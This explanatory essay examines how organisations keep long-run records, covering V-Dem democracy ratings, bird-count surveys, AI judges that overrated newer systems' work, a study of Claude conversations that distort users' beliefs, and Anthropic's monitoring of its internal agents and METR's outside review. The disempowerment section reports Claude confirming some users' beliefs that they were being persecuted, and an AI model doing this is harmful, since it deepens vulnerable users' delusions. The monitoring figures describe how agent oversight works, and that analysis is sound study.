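| How long did it take? | Almost three and a half years to publication | About five years from the legal warning to the change of policy | Unknown, for lack of an early baseline |

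Records helped only when someone was required to read them and could act on what they found. The Polish centres had the necessary figures by March 2022, but it was researchers already studying these clinics who compared them. A clinic outside such a project could keep the same figures for years without anyone comparing them. Publishing the paper did not oblige any clinic to change its practice.

Many people read the records in the Robodebt case. Lawyers had written the warning, officials knew about it, and tribunal members kept rejecting the method. But recipients and tribunal members could not end the scheme, and some of the officials who knew about the warning kept it from people who might have ended it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reports that it eventually obtained more than 958,000 documents, after issuing 180 formal notices to produce them. It recommended a legal duty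 for public servants to assist the Ombudsman, and a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. Both measures would give an outsider access to the evidence while a scheme is still running.

Airlines come closest to having a routine duty to check for lost skills, because they monitor flight data continuously and can order extra training. But the data mostly measure how well pilots and automation perform together. Casner and colleagues found out what the pilots could do alone by switching the automation off. The AI-free days in the Polish trial unintentionally served the same purpose. An organisation that never works without its automation has no comparable figures, however careful its record-keeping.

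Switching automation off can put people at risk. In Poland, doctors may have been less likely to find adenomas in patients they examined on AI-free days. Testing pilots in a simulator avoids this kind of risk. A welfare agency could also have run a safe test by asking an officer to check a random sample of debts by hand before it sent any letters. If one debt in ten was wrong, a sample of 50 would have had a 99.5% chance of including at least one error. But senior officials at the department already had a legal warning and public complaints, so the sample would have helped only if the officer had to send the results to someone outside the department who could suspend the scheme.

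## Long-run records and whether AI can keep them

Bird counters and democracy raters keep records for decades to track slow change. Few clinics, airlines or welfare offices do this. If records keep people's standards from drifting, the effect should be visible among people who work with them. AI systems have started to do similar work, and one AI company uses its own models to record how much it delegates to them.

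### Managers with access to old bird counts

Britain has public national figures for its breeding birds going back to the 1960s, so people who set targets for nature reserves should be unlikely to adopt a shifted baseline. Jones, who also led the earlier survey of 330 people's memories of British birds, tested this with 44 staff and volunteers on reserves in England in *The role of shifting baseline syndrome in conservation* (2021).

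Where possible, Jones interviewed two people from the same reserve, which produced 18 pairs for the main analysis. On average, the more experienced person had first visited the reserve 26 years earlier and the less experienced person about 7 years earlier. Jones asked about six species. Since the late 1960s, three had declined across England by 63% to 93%, and three had more than tripled. For each species, people estimated how many pairs of birds the reserve had, how many it could hold if staff managed it for that species alone, and how many they should aim for. If baselines had shifted, the less experienced people should have given lower maximums and less ambitious targets for the declining birds.

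The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any of the three questions for any species. But people with longer experience gave higher priority to one bird, the nuthatch, perhaps because they remembered when it was scarce. It has since become much more common.

*Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome* (2021), the journal version of the study, concludes that the syndrome may threaten conservation management less than researchers first thought. Its sample of 18 pairs is too small to support much confidence in this conclusion. A test with that many pairs has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average gap within pairs is at least about 0.7 standard deviations, which is fairly large. Jones calculated that confirming gaps as small as those observed in people's maximums would take 119 to 850 pairs, depending on the species, but England has perhaps 250 suitable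 pairs. Jones infers that any effect is too small to matter, but 18 pairs give a very imprecise estimate of the effect. If the observed gap were 0.2 standard deviations, the true gap could plausibly be more than three times as large, or zero.

Comparing colleagues only with each other is also a problem, because two people who work together, and may have set the reserve's targets together, could agree perfectly while sharing the same low baseline. To rule this out, Jones would have needed each reserve's own historical counts, since the documented declines were national and some reserves may have kept their skylarks while farms around them lost theirs.

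Jones suggests that access to old records could explain the agreement, along with training, conversation between colleagues and a strong interest in birds. Everyone in the study watched birds at least once a week. The study tested none of these explanations, and one participant doubted that the records were complete: "Things that we think we will remember are never recorded." People also don't always use the data they have, as with the goals for the Dogger Bank. A direct test would be to give half of the managers their reserve's oldest counts before asking them for targets, then check whether the records led them to aim higher for the declining birds than the other managers did.

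### How experts' judgements become democracy scores

People who track democracy over decades have to rely partly on judgement, because democracy has no unit that stays the same over time, as a skylark has since 1967. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg, asks experts on each country questions such as how often the government complies with court rulings it dislikes. The experts usually choose from about five ranked answers, and V-Dem generally aims for at least five experts per question.

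V-Dem uses a statistical model to account for some experts being stricter than others. The model treats each answer as a noisy reading of a true level that nobody can observe directly, and it estimates each expert's cut-off points between one answer and the next. Suppose the true level runs from 0 to 100, and a typical expert answers 2 for levels from 40 to 60 and 3 for levels from 60 to 80. A stricter expert might answer 2 for a country at 65. Detecting this strictness requires cases that several experts have rated, so V-Dem has some experts rate more than one country. It also asks experts to rate short descriptions of invented countries, so that everyone is judging the same facts.

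This corrects well for lasting differences between experts, but much less well for a change that all of them share. If every expert's cut-offs rise by 10 points, a country that stays at 65 drops from a 3 to a 2. It would also drop to a 2 if the cut-offs stayed the same and the country fell to 55. V-Dem could tell these cases apart by asking the same experts to re-rate an old description of an invented country. They would still give it a 3 if the real country had declined, but a 2 if they had become stricter.

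### The dispute over democratic decline

In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng asked whether experts' standards had changed. Most of the evidence for a worldwide decline in democracy came from expert ratings, so Little and Meng looked at indicators that are easier to observe, such as whether governments lose elections. These showed little global decline in recent years. Governments had jailed more journalists since the early 2000s, but fewer journalists had been killed for their work.

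Little and Meng considered two explanations for the gap between the ratings and the indicators. Experts may have become more pessimistic or stricter, perhaps because the news was full of stories about democracy in trouble, or leaders may have switched to subtler methods. The second explanation is what one would expect if creeping normality were at work, because a leader who hopes the public will get used to each step has good reason to avoid the acts that are easiest to count.

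Freedom House, which also publishes democracy ratings, replied in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*. Its ratings showed 17 years of gradual decline, and it attributed the disagreement to the range of indicators each side used. In *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, Edgell, Medzihorsky and colleagues on the V-Dem team ran several tests for growing pessimism among V-Dem's experts and found no evidence of it. They also argued that counting involves hidden judgements. Someone who counts jailed journalists, for instance, has to decide whether a blogger is a journalist and whether a tax conviction was a punishment for reporting.

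Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues tried to combine the two approaches in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*. They used observable facts about each country to predict its expert ratings, which shows what the ratings would be if they followed those facts consistently. The predicted scores declined, but later and less steeply than some of the original ratings. This is probably the most useful result in the dispute, because it keeps the breadth of the expert ratings while limiting how much a change of mood can affect them. The approach still can't detect ways of weakening democracy that leave no trace in the observable facts.

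Ukraine's V-Dem score shows why raters should record their reasons. *Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave* describes a new Ukrainian government with relatively free elections, varied media and no arrests of opposition leaders, yet the country's score fell. The experts may have been responding to the small dictatorships in Russian-controlled areas, or to the removal of Russian television after Russia invaded Crimea, but readers of the scores can only guess. If each expert had written one sentence explaining the rating, later researchers could have judged whether the standard had changed.

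Little and Meng replied in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* that they had wanted to provoke a debate about measurement and had not claimed to settle how global democracy had changed. The philosopher Sharon Crasnow (2025) later used the dispute in *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science* to argue that people mean several things when they call a measure objective. A count of lost elections is objective in that two people will usually get the same number, but it may be a poor measure of democracy if a government can win fairly counted elections after taking over the television stations. The research project Democratic Erosion (2025) describes the same trade-off in its guide to these measures, where it says that judgement leaves more room for bias but harder data can miss important parts of the erosion.

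The critics worried that experts had become stricter, which would exaggerate a decline. Experts who slowly got used to attacks on the courts would make the opposite mistake, and their record would hide a decline from everyone who relied on it.

### AI as a rater

An AI model could rate every country from 1950 to the present in a single week, under identical instructions, which no panel of experts could do. This would remove the problem of raters whose standards change between annual surveys. If the model's owner kept an exact copy, researchers could use the same rater again in twenty years.

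The model's ratings might still reflect the mood of the time, because its training text includes recent commentary on democratic decline. That text probably also includes the published V-Dem scores, so the model might reproduce them instead of rating the facts. Close agreement with V-Dem would therefore be weak evidence that an AI rater works. A better test would use descriptions of real countries with the names and dates removed, or descriptions of invented countries.

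Even an unchanged AI rater can go wrong when what it rates changes. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an automated judge that graded AI systems' work on realistic freelance projects. The organisation calibrated the judge against human evaluators on work by earlier AI systems, then used it to grade two newer ones.

| Systems graded | Success rate according to people | Success rate according to the AI judge |
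|---|---|---|
| Earlier systems | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

Human graders found that Opus 4.8 succeeded about two and a half times as often as the earlier systems, while the AI judge put the figure at about six times. The judge had not changed, but the newer systems' work was harder to grade, because checking it properly means opening and examining the project's files, which is itself demanding. The judge still ranked the systems in nearly the right order. An AI rater may be fairly reliable about the direction of a trend but badly wrong about its size, and people would have to grade a fresh sample of recent work each year to check its estimates.

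### Looking for disempowerment in conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI raters to look for a kind of loss that no public record covers. They asked how often a conversation with Claude could distort what users believe about the world, lead them to hand their moral judgements to the AI, or lead them to act against their own values. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud worked on both this study and *Gradual Disempowerment*, but this study concerns individuals and doesn't measure anyone's influence over institutions.

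The sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each type of risk in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The risk to a user's actions counted as mild if they occasionally asked "should I send this now?" and severe if they handed over many decisions in different parts of life.

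Severe risks were rare. The most common, the risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude confirmed a user's belief that relatives or government agents were persecuting them. Moderate or severe risks of any type were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%). The raters also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user regretting that they had sent a message Claude wrote. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. These figures are probably underestimates, because many users who regret something never come back to mention it.

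Sharma and colleagues compared the larger model's ratings with human ratings, and more than 95% were within one level. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a rater that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The first model also discarded about a tenth of the conversations it should have passed to the larger one.

In most groups of conversations with distorted beliefs, the risk grew as the conversation went on. A user might begin by suspecting one colleague and end up believing in a conspiracy that included the police. This resembles creeping normality on a very small scale, because the user might have rejected the final belief at the start. The study can't confirm this because it had no comparison group of users who were presented with the final belief without the gradual build-up.

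Sharma and colleagues looked for a longer-term trend in conversations on which users had left feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe risks appeared to rise, particularly after May 2025. The rise coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but the researchers do not attribute it to them. The people who leave feedback may also have changed. Suppose 2% of all conversations are risky throughout the year, and users are at first equally likely to leave feedback on any of them. If users become twice as likely to leave feedback on the risky ones, those will make up 3.9% of the feedback sample. Weekly random samples like the one from December would avoid this problem and could start a proper long-run record.

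Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe risks more often than to the average conversation. A company that judged its model by user satisfaction could therefore see its scores improve as these conversations became more common. Training on the same ratings might make them more common still. Sharma and colleagues also allow that people may have a lasting wish to defer to AI, in which case some of these users would have knowingly accepted doing so. A thumbs up at the end of a conversation doesn't show whether a user is one of them or would be dismayed a year later.

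### Anthropic's record of its own delegation

In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure of the share of its AI research and development that AI does. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the measure as a way for outsiders to see the pace of progress. It uses a scale from Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_, which lists more than sixty tasks in an AI company's research and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far AI can automate it. Epoch AI calls its list a first attempt.

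Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the upper levels. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it works without human involvement. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or 4, and none was at level 5.

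The jump from under 1% to 26% may exaggerate how abruptly the work changed, because it counts tasks that crossed a threshold. Suppose that in February the tasks were spread evenly between level 3 and level 4, and that AI's role in each then grew by about a quarter of a level. By August, roughly a quarter of the tasks would have crossed into level 4. Anthropic could show how much of the jump came from small shifts like these by publishing the share of work at every level each time it measures.

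Anthropic built the measure from its own records, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (凤凰网, 2026). The company took about 15,000 tasks from documents and Slack messages from July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the series goes back to August 2025. The earliest values therefore seem to be reconstructions, and they could omit tasks that people did in 2025 but had stopped doing by July 2026.

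To serve as a fixed reference, the index would need to keep its task list and the weight of each task constant. Suppose AI leads all routine coding, people lead all decisions about what to research, and coding makes up 20% of the work, so the index is 20%. If cheap AI labour then lets the company do six times as much coding and the same amount of deciding, coding becomes 60% of the work and the index rises to 60%, even though people still lead every kind of task they led before. An index with the original weights would stay at 20%. Both indexes are useful, since the one with updated weights shows how much of the company's work AI leads and the one with fixed weights shows whether people have given up tasks they used to lead.

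Choosing the AI judge is a harder problem. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. Replacing the judge with each new Claude model could shift the index, as happened with the insurance office's count of important claims, but the freelance-work judge shows that an old judge can fail on new kinds of work. Anthropic could have people rate a few hundred tasks from each period without knowing the date or the AI's rating, and publish how much the two sets of ratings differ. Records of how researchers spend their time would be another check that doesn't depend on an AI judge.

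Anthropic also published figures on how it supervises its agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect, and the monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 over the month. A second system reviews finished work, partly to detect behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of them to people.

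Business Today reports that this system flags one or two transcripts in a thousand. People therefore see something like one transcript in every one or two million. This is far too few for a person to notice a slow change by reading, so the monitor would have to detect it. The published figures could still serve as a baseline. If the number of agents doubled while people continued to review 50 transcripts a week, anyone with the August figures could work out that the share people read had halved.

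### An outside check, with most of the evidence removed

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's research from August to October 2026. It measured how fast the company's models were improving, not the share of work that Claude leads. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that by October the models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but was very uncertain about this figure.

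In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence, because employees answered with little thought and because a company does not speed up as much as its individual employees do. The polls still illustrate the risk of relying on staff's impressions to measure a change they are living through.

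METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would give others a roadmap. He also promised a report with the company's own analysis. His reason may be good, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgement while seeing little of the evidence behind it.

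Outside access led to a different reading of Anthropic's early-warning threshold for the risks of automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. When a threshold is open to interpretation, a company can approach it gradually and keep concluding that it has not reached it. An outside reader is more likely to disagree with that conclusion.

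### Who can revise or end a record

V-Dem recalculates its scores for past years with every annual release, because new answers change its estimates of how strict each expert is. A country's score for 2015 can change in 2026 even if nobody has learned anything new about 2015. V-Dem keeps its earlier releases available, so researchers can see each revision. Without them, scores that people treat as a fixed reference could change unnoticed.

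A record can also stop. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), a US government agency, ran a public database of weather disasters that had each caused at least $1 billion in damage, adjusted for inflation. In May 2025, it announced that it would stop updating the database, which covered 1980 to 2024. The old figures remained online, but without new ones, people could not use the database to tell whether later years were unusual. Later that year, Climate Central, a nonprofit, hired the scientist who had run the database and began publishing new figures.

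Climate Central could do this because the old figures were public and somebody outside the agency knew the method. Nobody outside Anthropic could continue its index this way, because it depends on the company's internal messages and documents. Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators from several organisations monitor such figures, and it could give them copies of the task list, the rating instructions and the original ratings. If the company later changed its method or stopped publishing, the evaluators would still have the first values, but they would need continued access to the company's records to add new ones.
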